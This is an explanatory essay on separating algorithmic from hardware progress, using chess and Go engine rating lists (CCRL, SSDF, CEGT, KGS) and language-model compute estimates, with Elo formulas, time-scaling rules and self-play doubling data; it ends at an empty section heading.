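# Separating algorithmic from hardware progress in chess, Go and changing machine-learning benchmarks

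## What is being separated, and the units used to measure it

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get better results from the same amount of computation or the same results from less. Hardware progress means better machines, which perform more operations per second or per dollar. A rise in a program's score usually reflects both, and sometimes the test has changed as well. Researchers have long tried to separate the two in computer chess, because programs have played rated opponents under stable rules since the 1970s. The same problem arises in machine learning, where developers train a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand, but more factors change at once.

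In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which publishes a rating list for chess programs, recorded a sudden jump at the top of its list that shows why hardware and algorithmic progress are hard to separate. *Historic trends in chess AI* (AI Impacts) counts the jump as a four-year discontinuity, meaning about four years of ordinary progress at once. The association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with four times as many processor cores. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had overtaken the old leader, Rybka 2.3.1. The jump alone could not show which change mattered, so *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used other evidence. Two other rating lists had kept their hardware and still showed a large jump when the new Rybka appeared. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly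 the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. Both the hardware and the new program had therefore contributed.

### Ratings

Those points are Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system for the United States Chess Federation. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. If one player stands *d* points above another, that player's expected score per game is

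expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. To go the other way, from a match result to a rating difference, solve for *d*:

d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

Grace reports that a Go program of middling strength has roughly a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. That is an advantage of about 108 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.65/0.35)).

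The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, calls a rating scale "an open-ended floating scale" with no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The numbers are set within a rating pool, a group of players rated by their results against each other, and ratings from different pools share no common zero. For example, players' ratings on the website Chess.com are more than 200 points higher than those of the World Chess Federation (FIDE), according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). Games between computers do not connect to the human pool at all, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. A program rated 3,400 on one list may well be weaker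 than a program rated 3,300 on another.

Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan imagines an engine that can draw some fixed share of its games against any opponent. If it draws 20% and loses the rest, it scores 10%, and the Elo formula puts even a perfect opponent only 382 points above it. Near such a ceiling, ratings would flatten even if programmers kept finding ways for engines to play equally well with less computation.

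### Search, and why speed buys depth

A chess engine is a chess program without its board display. Its evaluation turns a position into a number, with a pawn worth about 100, a rook about 500, and adjustments for factors such as king safety. The evaluation is crude, so the engine also searches. It generates every legal move, then every reply, and so on to some depth, evaluates the positions at the end, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Each position examined is called a node, and depth is measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

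Searching deeper is difficult because the number of nodes grows so quickly. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. At 35 moves per position, there are 1,225 lines of play two plies deep, about 1.5 million at four plies and 1.8 billion at six.

Engines avoid much of this work. Suppose an engine has found a move worth 3 and is examining a second. If the opponent's first reply limits the second move's value to 2, the engine can reject that move without looking at the remaining replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. At best, each extra ply multiplies the work by only the square root of the number of moves, or about 6. Riskier shortcuts, such as searching less deeply after moves that looked poor in the previous round, can miss good moves, but according to Regan they bring the figure below 2.

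How much a faster computer helps depends on the method it runs. If each extra ply multiplies the nodes by *b*, a machine *s* times faster gains log(s)/log(b) plies. With *b* at 6, a sixfold speed-up buys one ply, the estimate Grace takes from the computer-chess historians Levy and Newborn. With *b* at 2, the same speed-up adds about 2.6 plies, though the engine searches those plies less completely because it prunes more.

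Because clock speeds and time limits vary, people often measure the compute used for a chess move in nodes per move, which is nodes per second times seconds per move. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) calculates this figure for one rating list, where 9.2 million nodes per second and 4 seconds per move give 36.8 million nodes per move.

Go programs of the late 2000s instead used Monte Carlo search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position and favours the moves that turn out well. Each simulated line is called a playout. Grace considers the number of playouts per move a very good stand-in for compute, and it is a good one at least within a single program. In a 2008 study that she cites, the strong program MoGo needed 64 playouts to match what the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. This 16-fold reduction in playouts is an equal reduction in computation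 only if a playout takes the same amount of computation in both programs. Node counts have the same limitation, since an engine with a more elaborate evaluation does more arithmetic at each node.

### Where the compute comes from, and when it is used

An engine can examine more nodes because its chip is faster, because it runs on more chips, or because it runs for longer. Only better chips count as hardware progress. The other two gains come from spending more money on the same hardware or waiting longer for a result.

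These changes also differ in how much they improve play. Chess engines do not get the full benefit of extra processor cores because the search is hard to split among them. Grace tries to attribute the 120 points from the Swedish list to the separate changes. Results from another list suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the processors, and the Swedish association had doubled them twice. Moving from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system was worth about 30 points. That leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed, which is oddly little and mostly shows how imprecise such estimates are.

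In machine learning, much of the growth in compute has come from more spending rather than better chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would account for only about 1.4-fold a year. On that rough comparison, the remaining factor of 2.9 a year came from more chips or longer runs. Labelling the whole 4.1-fold growth "hardware" would therefore count extra spending as better chips.

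Compute can also be divided by when it is used. Inference compute is what a finished program uses each time it moves or answers, and training compute is what went into producing the program. A classical chess engine uses nearly all of its compute during play. Some is used beforehand, to tune the evaluation with huge numbers of test games and to build the tables of solved endgames that some engines consult. The tables for positions with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes. Christiano, who proposed an experiment on old and new engines, wanted to exclude such aids where they took more computation than the old engine's developers could have had available, or at least to measure their influence.

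A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it uses much of its compute during this training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates training compute as about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. The inference compute it then uses on a question can be small or large, depending on how long its developers let it work.

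Newer game engines have moved in the same direction. Replying to Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), one reader says that KataGo, a Go program built on a neural network, reaches a 5-dan rank on the Online Go Server with one processor core and a single playout per move. Older programs, the reader adds, could not reach that rank on large computing clusters. KataGo seems to need almost no computation when measured in playouts, but that measure leaves out the computation used to train it.

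### Compute-equivalent gain

The improvement from a better method can be measured by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues call one method twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. More generally, Gundlach and colleagues define a new method's compute-equivalent gain as the factor f(C) for which it performs as well with compute C/f(C) as the old method does with C. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations and the new one 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the term to Davidson and colleagues.

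The gain f(C) depends on C. In the earlier chess example, the old search multiplies its nodes by 6 with each ply and the new one multiplies them by 2. Suppose that equal depth means equal strength, which is generous given what pruning can miss. At six plies the old search needs 46,656 nodes and the new one 64, a gain of 729. At ten plies they need about 60 million and 1,024, a gain of 59,049, although only the depth has changed. Because f(C) grows as about C^0.61 in this example, the gain has no single value, and a claim that the new search is "a thousand times more efficient" means little unless the depth is given.

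A scale-dependent innovation is an improvement whose gain grows or shrinks with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of one in language models, and warn that measured progress can then look exponential against one old method and be zero against another. Christiano saw the same problem in chess. Programmers write new engines for the computers of their day, so a comparison at modern strength mixes software improvements that would have helped on any machine with those that suit powerful ones. His remedy was to compare the engines at both the old level of play and the new one.

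A real match can put a lower bound on the gain from better software without any formula. Regan cites one in which an engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster, so at that level of play the newer program was worth more than a fiftyfold increase in hardware speed.

People also describe progress as a percentage split, which is a different quantity. Another reply to Christiano estimates that Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, gained about 700 rating points over eight years at constant compute, and 375 from faster computers in the same period. Better methods therefore account for about 65% of the total gain. The same reply assumes that each doubling of compute adds about 70 points. At that rate, 700 points equal ten doublings, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1,000.

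The 375 does not hold up well. It is supposed to follow from a 400-fold rise in compute, but at 70 points per doubling a 400-fold rise gives about 605 points. With that correction the methods' share drops to 54%. The factor of 1,000 does not move at all, because it never depended on how much faster computers became. It has a weakness of its own, though. Another commenter thought 70 points per doubling too high, and at 50 points the same 700 would equal fourteen doublings, a factor of more than 16,000. A modest error in the value of a doubling becomes an enormous one in the factor. (The same commenter thought the 700 was too high as well, since matches between versions of one engine exaggerate the gain.)

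Ho and colleagues report both kinds of figure for language models. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. This is because halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, while the compute used grew 4.1-fold a year.

### What can change in the test

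This section has so far assumed that the test stays the same. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare programs, often change. Organisers may change the questions, the scoring rule or the conditions of the run between versions.

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and the problems in their competitions changed from year to year. Organisers drew some of the new problems from the same random distributions as before, but about half of those had a solution and half had none, and the two halves took very different amounts of time. Grace found that the median solving time jumped around depending on which half the middle problem fell in, so she compared the 25th and 75th percentiles instead.

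A new scoring rule can change results even when ability stays the same. In March 2024 FIDE corrected the lower part of its rating scale, and a player rated 1000 went to 1400 overnight. Something similar probably happened on one of the engine lists in 2012, when all the top programs lost around 200 points at once. The programs were the same as the month before, so Grace suspects that the rating method was adjusted.

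The conditions of a run include the hardware and the time limit. On the KGS Go Server, the source of much of the data on Go programs, entrants could use any machine they liked and tended to bring better ones to more important tournaments. For a language model, the conditions also include the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and limits its attempts. Ho and colleagues leave such additions out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, because something like a prompt to reason step by step can raise a model's score after its training is over. Some of these changes also change the amount of compute used. A longer time limit, for example, increases inference compute, so an analyst who corrects separately for the time limit and for inference compute will subtract the same improvement twice.

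## How chess and Go rating lists hold hardware constant

Organisers of a rating list that runs for decades have to account for computers getting faster. Chess organisers have tried testing every program on one machine. They have also let testers use their own computers and adjusted the thinking time so that a program does about the same amount of searching on each.

### Scaling the time limit to the machine

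CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) is a group of volunteers who test engines on their own computers. Engines on its main list originally had 40 minutes for every 40 moves on a reference machine, an Athlon 64 3800+ running at 2.4 GHz. Testers with other computers had to work out an equivalent time limit.

To do so, the tester downloaded one particular copy of a chess engine called Crafty (version 19.17, in a 32-bit build that used a single processor). Other versions might run faster or slower, so everyone needed the same file. The tester then ran Crafty's built-in speed test, left the computer alone until it finished, and read off the elapsed time. The reference machine took 48 seconds, which gives the limit in minutes for 40 moves:

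T = 40 × seconds / 48 = seconds / 1.2

For a computer that took 55 seconds, the formula gave 45.83 minutes, so its engines got 46. An overclocked Core 2 Duo took 28 seconds, which gave a limit of about 23 minutes, and a 3 GHz Pentium 4 took 68 seconds, which gave about 57. The rule only works if testers apply it correctly, and one newcomer to the CCRL forum reported a limit of 27 minutes for a time of 35 seconds, where the formula gives 29.

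Testers adjust time limits so that an engine examines the same number of positions on different computers. If a computer runs Crafty at half the reference speed, it gets twice the time, so any engine that slows down by the same factor as Crafty will examine as many positions as it would have on the reference machine. CCRL switched its reference to a dual-core Athlon X2 4600+ in January 2007 because its testers were by then running many games on several processors. It kept the same time limits because Crafty's test took equally long on the old and new reference machines.

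CCRL later replaced both the speed test and the machine. The test program is now Stockfish 10, the reference is an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz, and the main limit is 15 minutes for 40 moves. A reply to Banks's *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)* gives the details. The reference machine completes the test in 2,054 milliseconds, so

T = milliseconds / 2054 × 15

The test always searches exactly 3,939,338 nodes, so a tester who sees another number has the wrong version. In *CCRL Blitz conditions*, a forum user named Ferdy reported that the test took 3,010 milliseconds on an older i7-2600K, which gives a time limit of 22 minutes. At the reference speed of 1.9 million nodes per second and an average of 22.5 seconds per move, Stockfish 10 searches about 43 million nodes per move.

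Most of the cut in the limit from 40 minutes to 15 reflects the faster reference machine, not a reduction in how much the engines can compute. Ferdy also ran the old Crafty test and got a limit of 2 minutes for CCRL's old four-minute blitz games. That corresponds to 20 minutes on the old 40-minute list, close to the 22 minutes that the new rule gives for the same computer. The check is rough, because if he rounded to a whole minute, the true value of the 20-minute figure could be anywhere from 15 to 25.

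*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) confirms that CCRL still uses this yardstick. The i7-4770K dates from 2013, but its age does not affect the arithmetic, because testers need only the number 2,054, not the machine. People outside the group can use the rule too. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, replied to Banks that he had been estimating the equivalent time limit crudely. With the formula, he played nine skill settings of Komodo 14 at home against engines from the CCRL list and placed them between 1531 and 2778 on its scale.

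### What the testers fix and what they leave open

CCRL also controls what engines can use besides processor time. It gives every engine in a match the same 128 or 256 megabytes of memory for its hash table, which stores positions the engine has already examined so that it need not examine them again. It requires general-purpose opening books, which are collections of prepared first moves, and cuts them off after 12 moves per side. Engines must switch off their own books to take part. They may consult tables of solved endgames with four or five pieces, but they may not learn from one rated game to the next. They also may not ponder, which means thinking during the opponent's turn.

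These rules let testers choose their own opening books and the software that runs the games, and some testers let that software declare a draw when both engines evaluate the position as equal. The engines also do not always receive the intended settings. In one CCRL forum post, a user complained that Arena, a permitted interface, sometimes failed to pass on the chosen amount of memory.

CCRL deliberately does not correct for the largest hardware difference, the number of processors an engine can use. The Crafty speed test used one processor even on a four-processor machine, so an engine that could use the others did not get a shorter time limit. Kirill Kryukov, who administers the CCRL forum, described the ability to use several processors as the engine's "own advantage", to be reflected in its rating. Such an engine also gets more memory, with a hash table twice as large for two processors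 and four times as large for four.

The effect appears in a similar list, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), which rated Rybka 3 at 3103 on one processor, 3154 on two and 3192 on four (Werner 2009). The software is the same in all three entries, so the 89 points between the first and last come from hardware. Both groups label their entries with the number of processors, so an analyst can compare entries that used the same number. Someone who follows only the top of the list over the years may mistake a move from one processor to four for better programming.

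CCRL also assumes that switching computers changes every engine's speed by the same factor as Stockfish 10's. Suppose a new computer runs Stockfish 10 twice as fast as the reference machine but runs another engine three times as fast. CCRL would halve the time limit, and the other engine would search 1.5 times as many nodes as it did on the reference machine, so its rating would rise without any change in its code.

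This is a practical problem because engines have changed since Stockfish 10. That version evaluates positions with handwritten rules, while most of today's strong engines use small neural networks. These networks run much faster with AVX2, processor instructions that handle many numbers in one step, and Banks notes that CCRL now tests AVX2 versions where they exist. The i7-2600K in the earlier example has no AVX2, so a neural-network engine would probably lose more speed on it than Stockfish 10 does, and would then search fewer nodes in 22 minutes there than in 15 minutes on the reference machine. The choice of Stockfish 10 build also matters slightly. A build that uses one extra processor instruction finished the test on the i7-2600K in 2,903 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 21.2 minutes instead of 22.

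### Engines that run on graphics cards

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) does most of its computation on a graphics card, where it runs a large neural network. A test of the main processor barely predicts how fast Lc0 will search, so CCRL's scaling rule cannot set its time limit. CCRL therefore includes the hardware in the entry's name. In September 2026, its list for Fischer random chess, in which the starting position varies, had an entry called "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050 BT4-it332", which gives the program version, graphics card and neural network. The entry was rated 4080, tied for fourth place.

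That rating applies to Lc0 on one card. It can be compared with the rating of a later Lc0 version on the same card, but comparing it with Stockfish's rating on a processor requires a way to equate the two kinds of hardware. Equal node counts don't mean equal computation, because Lc0 does far more arithmetic at each node. Matching the machines by price would probably give a different result from matching them by electricity use.

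The organisers of the engine tournament TCEC chose the hardware for each engine, and spectators argued about the choice. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Ed Schröder asked whether it was fair that Stockfish could use 512 processor threads while Lc0 had eight RTX 5090 cards. Stockfish had won the last six finals between the two, but there is no agreed way to equate processor threads with graphics cards, so those wins show only that Stockfish was stronger with that allocation.

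### Naming the machine instead

The Swedish association, SSDF, holds hardware constant by naming the machine in every entry, so one program on two computers counts as two competitors. Programs play 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves in each further hour, and matches between PC programs use two separate computers joined by a cable, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Unlike CCRL, SSDF lets programs keep their own opening books, and the notes to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) show that several new entrants use them. A better book can therefore raise a program's SSDF rating.

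Every few years SSDF adds a faster machine. Thoralf Karlsson, then its chairman, described one such change in ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists* (2002). The association had begun using a 450 MHz K6-2 in 1999 and had since added a 1,200 MHz Athlon. On the K6-2, Hiarcs 8.0 had a rating of 2591, which was 64 points above the previous version, Hiarcs 7.32. On the Athlon, Hiarcs 8.0 reached 2671, so the faster machine added 80 points. Karlsson had no rating for an earlier Hiarcs on the Athlon, so nobody could tell whether the new version's lead was as large on the faster machine.

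By 2022 the two machines in use were a four-core Q6600 at 2.4 GHz and an eight-core Ryzen 1800X at 3.6 GHz. Five programs on the May 2022 list have a rating on each:

| Program | Q6600 | Ryzen 1800X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron 5.01 | 3330 | 3356 | 26 |
| Stockfish 9 | 3439 | 3476 | 37 |
| Pedone 3.1 | 3359 | 3423 | 64 |
| Booot 6.5 | 3359 | 3426 | 67 |
| Marvin 5.1.0 | 3218 | 3321 | 103 |

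Most of these ratings have a margin of error of about 40 points either way, and the margin on a difference between two of them is wider. All five programs could have gained the same 60 points, so the ratings don't establish that Marvin makes far better use of a modern processor than Chiron does.

The differences also depend on games that these programs did not play. Chiron's 280 games on the Q6600 were all against other programs on a Q6600. On the Ryzen, it played seven programs on Ryzens and one on a graphics card. Its own games therefore don't measure how the two groups of machines compare, and the 26-point difference depends on other games that connect the two parts of the list.

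A rating based on a small sample can be misleading, as an old chess computer on the same list shows. The Mephisto Roma II of 1989 runs the same program as the Mephisto Roma of 1987, but at 10 MHz instead of 12, so it should be slightly weaker. After 100 games, however, its rating was 27 points higher. SSDF says in its notes that it expects the rating to fall.

### The change of machine in 2008

SSDF's most disputed hardware change was the move from the Athlon to the Q6600 in 2008. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports that critics had complained about the association's outdated computers. Ratings have no fixed zero, so SSDF needed games between the two machines to place programs running on the Q6600 on the existing scale. In the early results Lejeune collected in *SSDF results on a Quad 6600*, Deep Shredder 11 on the Q6600 scored 92 points in 120 games against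 three programs with an average rating of 2888 running on Athlons. That 77% score corresponds to a lead of about 207 points, or a rating near 3095. Lejeune's slightly different calculation gave 3102.

Some of those who replied disliked these matches. Norm Pollock called the comparison apples against oranges, since one side started with an enormous advantage, and he wanted SSDF to close the old list and open a new one. Tony Thomas answered that a new list would then have no connection to the old. Uri Blass added that Rybka had an enormous advantage over Deep Fritz 8 on equal hardware as well, and nobody proposed a separate list for Rybka. For measuring progress, Thomas and Blass have the better case. Two unconnected lists would each give a clean ranking, but they could not show how much the new machine had added. (The price of joining them is that any error in the connecting games shifts everything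 on the new machine.)

The new machine and Rybka 3 then appeared on the published list at the same time. As described earlier, Grace used CCRL's ratings for the Rybka family to estimate the effect of the other hardware changes. Subtracting that estimate from the average 120-point gain left 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed.

The subtraction allows a wider range. Two doublings of processors are worth 60 to 120 points, and adding 30 for the operating system makes 90 to 150. Subtracting that from 120 leaves between −30 and 30 points for the faster clock. A faster clock cannot have made the programs weaker, so the high estimate for processors must be too high for the average program on the Swedish list. The estimate comes from one family of engines, while the 120 is an average over many, some of which may have used four cores poorly.

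Some programs' gains differed from 120 points. ChessBase reports that Deep Fritz 11 on the Q6600 was rated 166 points above Fritz 11 on the Athlon. The "Deep" label marks a version written for several processors, so the program differs as well as the machine.

On CCRL, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated about 200 points below Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware. Grace found that virtually all the progress since 2006 had come in a single jump. The leader's rating on the Swedish list then fell about as often as it rose. *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* (Karlsson, 2010) still ranked Deep Rybka 3 first. Grace points out that a falling top rating makes little sense as a record of the best available play, because the older programs still exist.

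### When the scale moves

Ratings on a list can also change when its organisers redefine the scale. In its early years, SSDF repeatedly lowered all its ratings to keep them in line with human players' ratings. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records two cuts in 1985, of 49 and 23 points, smaller ones in each of the next three years, and one of about 70 points in 1989. In 2000 the association subtracted another 100 points because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with humans'. The cuts total about 280 points.

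The cuts matter when comparing SSDF ratings from different years. Grace estimated from a record of year-end ratings that the leading SSDF program gained 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. If that record contains the ratings as SSDF first published them, the cuts removed up to 13 points a year from the measured gain, and the programs gained closer to 63 a year against one another.

Whether 63 is a better figure depends on why the ratings had been too high. Tomic argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (May 2000) that subtracting a constant could not solve the problem, because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with human ratings and the bottom programs' were too low. He blamed the pool, in which every program relied on much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and prepared openings. If a gap of 150 points between two programs would be only 100 among human players,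 taking 100 points from both still leaves a gap of 150. On that view, both the points gained per year and the points added by a faster machine are inflated.

The CEGT list had an even larger shift, the drop of around 200 points in early 2012 mentioned earlier. Grace considered whether this drop corrected a jump of about the same size in CEGT's ratings at the end of 2008, but rejected the idea because CCRL and SSDF had also recorded the 2008 jump. Comparing CEGT's top ratings in 2007 and 2012 would therefore miss most of a real improvement. CCRL's ratings have moved for similar reasons. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that the last jumps in her chart of its ratings probably came from experiments with the rating method.

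Such shifts are easy to cause, because all the ratings on a list depend on a starting rating that someone enters by hand. In 2009 Werner apologised for small differences from CEGT's earlier figures. He had entered the wrong starting rating, which moved every engine's rating by one point.

Organisers can also restart a rating list from scratch. By September 2026 CCRL had archived its old 40-moves-in-2-minutes blitz games, and one tester had restarted its list for Chess324, another variant with altered starting positions. Stockfish 18 was then rated 3829 on the Chess324 list and 4093 on the Fischer random list, and the engine Reckless 0.9.0 was rated 3822 and 4101. These gaps of about 270 points don't show that either program is better at Fischer random than at Chess324.

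The safest way to compare an engine from 2007 with one from 2012 is to look up both engines' ratings for the same number of processors on the 2012 list, so that any shift in the scale affects both equally.

### Go servers

Go programs earned many of their best-known ratings on the KGS Go Server, where they played both humans and one another. These games tied KGS ratings directly to human strength, a link that SSDF had to approximate by repeatedly lowering its ratings. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace that estimates from before KGS were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. On KGS, the program Zen19 improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. A dan is a rank among strong players, and each step is worth about one handicap stone.

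It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement of one dan a year came from better programming. KGS rates an account regardless of the hardware its program runs on. If a programmer moves the program from a desktop computer to a cluster, the account's rating rises just as it would after an improvement to the code. Separating the effects of hardware and programming would require a dated record of the machine used in each game.

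Even with such a record, CCRL's method would be difficult to apply to KGS. CCRL compensates for a fast computer by shortening the time limit equally for both engines, but a shorter limit on KGS would also make the human opponent play worse. Counting a cluster's processors would not be enough to correct for its hardware either. Grace cites experiments with the Go program Pachi in which clusters without fast shared memory gained less from added computation than a single machine did.

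A 2008 study on another Go server, CGOS, avoided the problem by fixing the number of playouts per move. This was the comparison of MoGo and FatMan described earlier, in which each step up in level doubled a program's computation. A slow computer takes longer to complete 1,024 playouts but still completes them all, so the machine's speed no longer matters. The time limit on a CCRL list only approximates this, because CCRL uses Crafty or Stockfish 10 to predict how fast every other engine will run.

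Fixing the number of playouts requires control over the programs, which the study had and KGS did not. It also holds computation constant only within each program, so comparing the computation of two programs would still require timing both on the same machine.

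## How much playing strength a doubling of compute buys

To work out how much of a program's improvement came from hardware, an analyst needs to know how many rating points a faster machine adds. Testers usually measure this with a self-match, in which a program plays a copy of itself that searches one ply less, examines half as many nodes or gets half the time. Both sides run the same code, so a lopsided score can only come from the difference in search.

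Everything else must be equal too. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) says both copies must have the same opening book and the same amount of memory, even if the deeper search would run faster with more. In his own matches, he played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

The three handicaps measure slightly different things. A node limit gives the same match on a fast or slow computer. A time limit is closer to tournament play, but the result also depends on how the engine manages its clock. A depth limit is the hardest to convert into compute, because the compute needed to search one ply varies between programs and positions. As Heinz points out, the stated depth is also only nominal, because most programs still cut some lines short and extend others.

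### Points per ply

Ken Thompson pioneered the method in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. In his first experiment, versions of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper or shallower, and each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In a second experiment, he and Joe Condon had every version from 4 to 9 plies play 20 games against every other, and the average gain was 217 points a ply. Grace cites Levy and Newborn, who put the gain at around 200 points a ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and lower above that.

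Newborn had suggested a simpler rule, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. This is consistent with the per-ply figures. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about 2.46 doublings and adds about 246 points under Newborn's rule.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because 20 games establish very little. Heinz gives the standard error of a program that scores a share *w* of the points in *n* games as

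s = √(w(1 − w) / n)

and the 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *w*. A gain of 217 points corresponds to about 15.5 points out of 20. The standard error is then 0.093, so the range runs from 59% to 96%, or from about 65 to 540 rating points. One such match can't tell a ply worth 100 points from a ply worth 400.

Later experiments had the same problem. Hitech gained 195 points per ply, and Lotech, a version of it with less chess knowledge, gained 232, but each match had only 16 games, too few to show that extra search helps a less knowledgeable program more. Zugzwang, which ran on many processors, gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine doublings, with no decline in the gains. The Turk seemed to gain more from each ply as it searched deeper. Heinz re-analysed all the published chess experiments and found that none could measure the differences with any confidence.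 He thought each match needed at least 1,000 games.

He then played 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The results showed, with 95% confidence, that the value of an extra ply was not constant over that range. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

The ply is an even worse unit for newer engines. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, gives self-match results for Stockfish 9 at each depth. The second ply added only 23 rating points, the ninth added 254, and around depth 25 a ply added 20 to 30. Stockfish skips so many moves that its shallowest searches are poor. The older engine ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched 4 plies, but only 30% when both searched 12. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, estimated in *Computer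 Chess Strength* that a ply now adds about 50 points, and often takes less than a doubling of time. His 50 points are therefore not directly comparable with Thompson's 200, which required two or three doublings.

### Points per doubling

Counting nodes avoids this problem. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of its day, play itself with 2,000 nodes per move against 4,000, then 4,000 against 8,000, and so on up to 16 million. He played about 5,000 games at each of the first six steps and about 1,000 at each of the last four.

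| Doubling | Nodes per move | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2k to 4k | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 4k to 8k | 280 | 18% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 8k to 16k | 237 | 23% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 16k to 32k | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 32k to 64k | 179 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 64k to 128k | 156 | 38% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 128k to 256k | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 256k to 512k | 134 | 47% | 5.4 |
| 9 | 512k to 1,024k | 115 | 51% | 4.8 |
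| 10 | 1,024k to 2,048k | 93 | 57% | 4.1 |
| 11 | 2,048k to 4,096k | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 12 | 4,096k to 8,192k | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |
| 13 | 8,192k to 16,384k | 68 | 67% | 3.9 |

The first eleven doublings add up to 1,920 points. At a flat 70 points per doubling, a common rule of thumb, they would add only 770. If an analyst applied the flat rule to two rating-list entries 1,920 points apart, knowing that one had searched 2,048 times as many nodes, the analyst would attribute 770 points to compute and the other 1,150 to better programming, even though both entries were the same program.

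The error also affects compute-equivalent gains. At 2,000 nodes per move, a 300-point improvement is equivalent to one doubling of compute. From about a million nodes upwards, four doublings add 318 points, so the same improvement is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of almost 16.

A constant gain per doubling can still work over a short range. Newborn's 100 points per doubling fits Houdini at around a million nodes per move, and 70 fits it at around 10 million. Regan noted in *The New Chess World Champion* that the accepted figure had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in ten years. Some of that fall is to be expected as computers get faster, because each doubling starts from a larger search.

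Laskos fitted a curve to his results so that he could estimate the gains at the longer time limits of the rating lists:

gain from doubling n = 323.4 / (1 + 0.0602 × n^1.592)

Here *n* counts doublings from 2,000 nodes. The formula gives about 71 points for the thirteenth doubling, and he measured 68. For one processor core, he estimated that a doubling adds about 70 points at CCRL's limit of 4 minutes for 40 moves, 55 at 40 minutes and 45 at two hours.

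He also summed the predicted gains to infinity, which put a perfect player at about 4,870 on CCRL's scale, some 1,700 points above Houdini. That estimate is not very reliable, because it depends on which formula is used. Laskos had proposed a second formula, 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the node count, which fits the same matches about as well. Another forum member summed 50 million terms of it and got a limit of roughly 4,540 to 4,590. Laskos replied that the second formula was not meant for such large searches, but no match has tested the first formula on searches that large either.

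Adding the steps raises a further difficulty. Uri Blass objected in the same discussion that a program with *n* nodes might lose to one with 4*n* by less than the two separate doublings suggest. Laskos expected the opposite, if anything. The matches in *Experiments* allow a check, because Stockfish 9 also played against copies with four and eight times as much time:

| Slower side's time for 40 moves | Time ratio | Sum of the doublings | Direct match |
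|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4 | 203 | 189 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 177 | 170 |
| 15 seconds | 8 | 286 | 253 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 243 | 215 |

The direct result is smaller every time, as Blass guessed. This suggests that Houdini's total of 1,920 points is somewhat too high, but the evidence is modest because the rows share some matches and the smaller gaps are within sampling error. Nobody could check that total directly, because at a difference of 1,920 points the weaker side would score about one point in 63,000 games.

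### The Stockfish ladder and its errors

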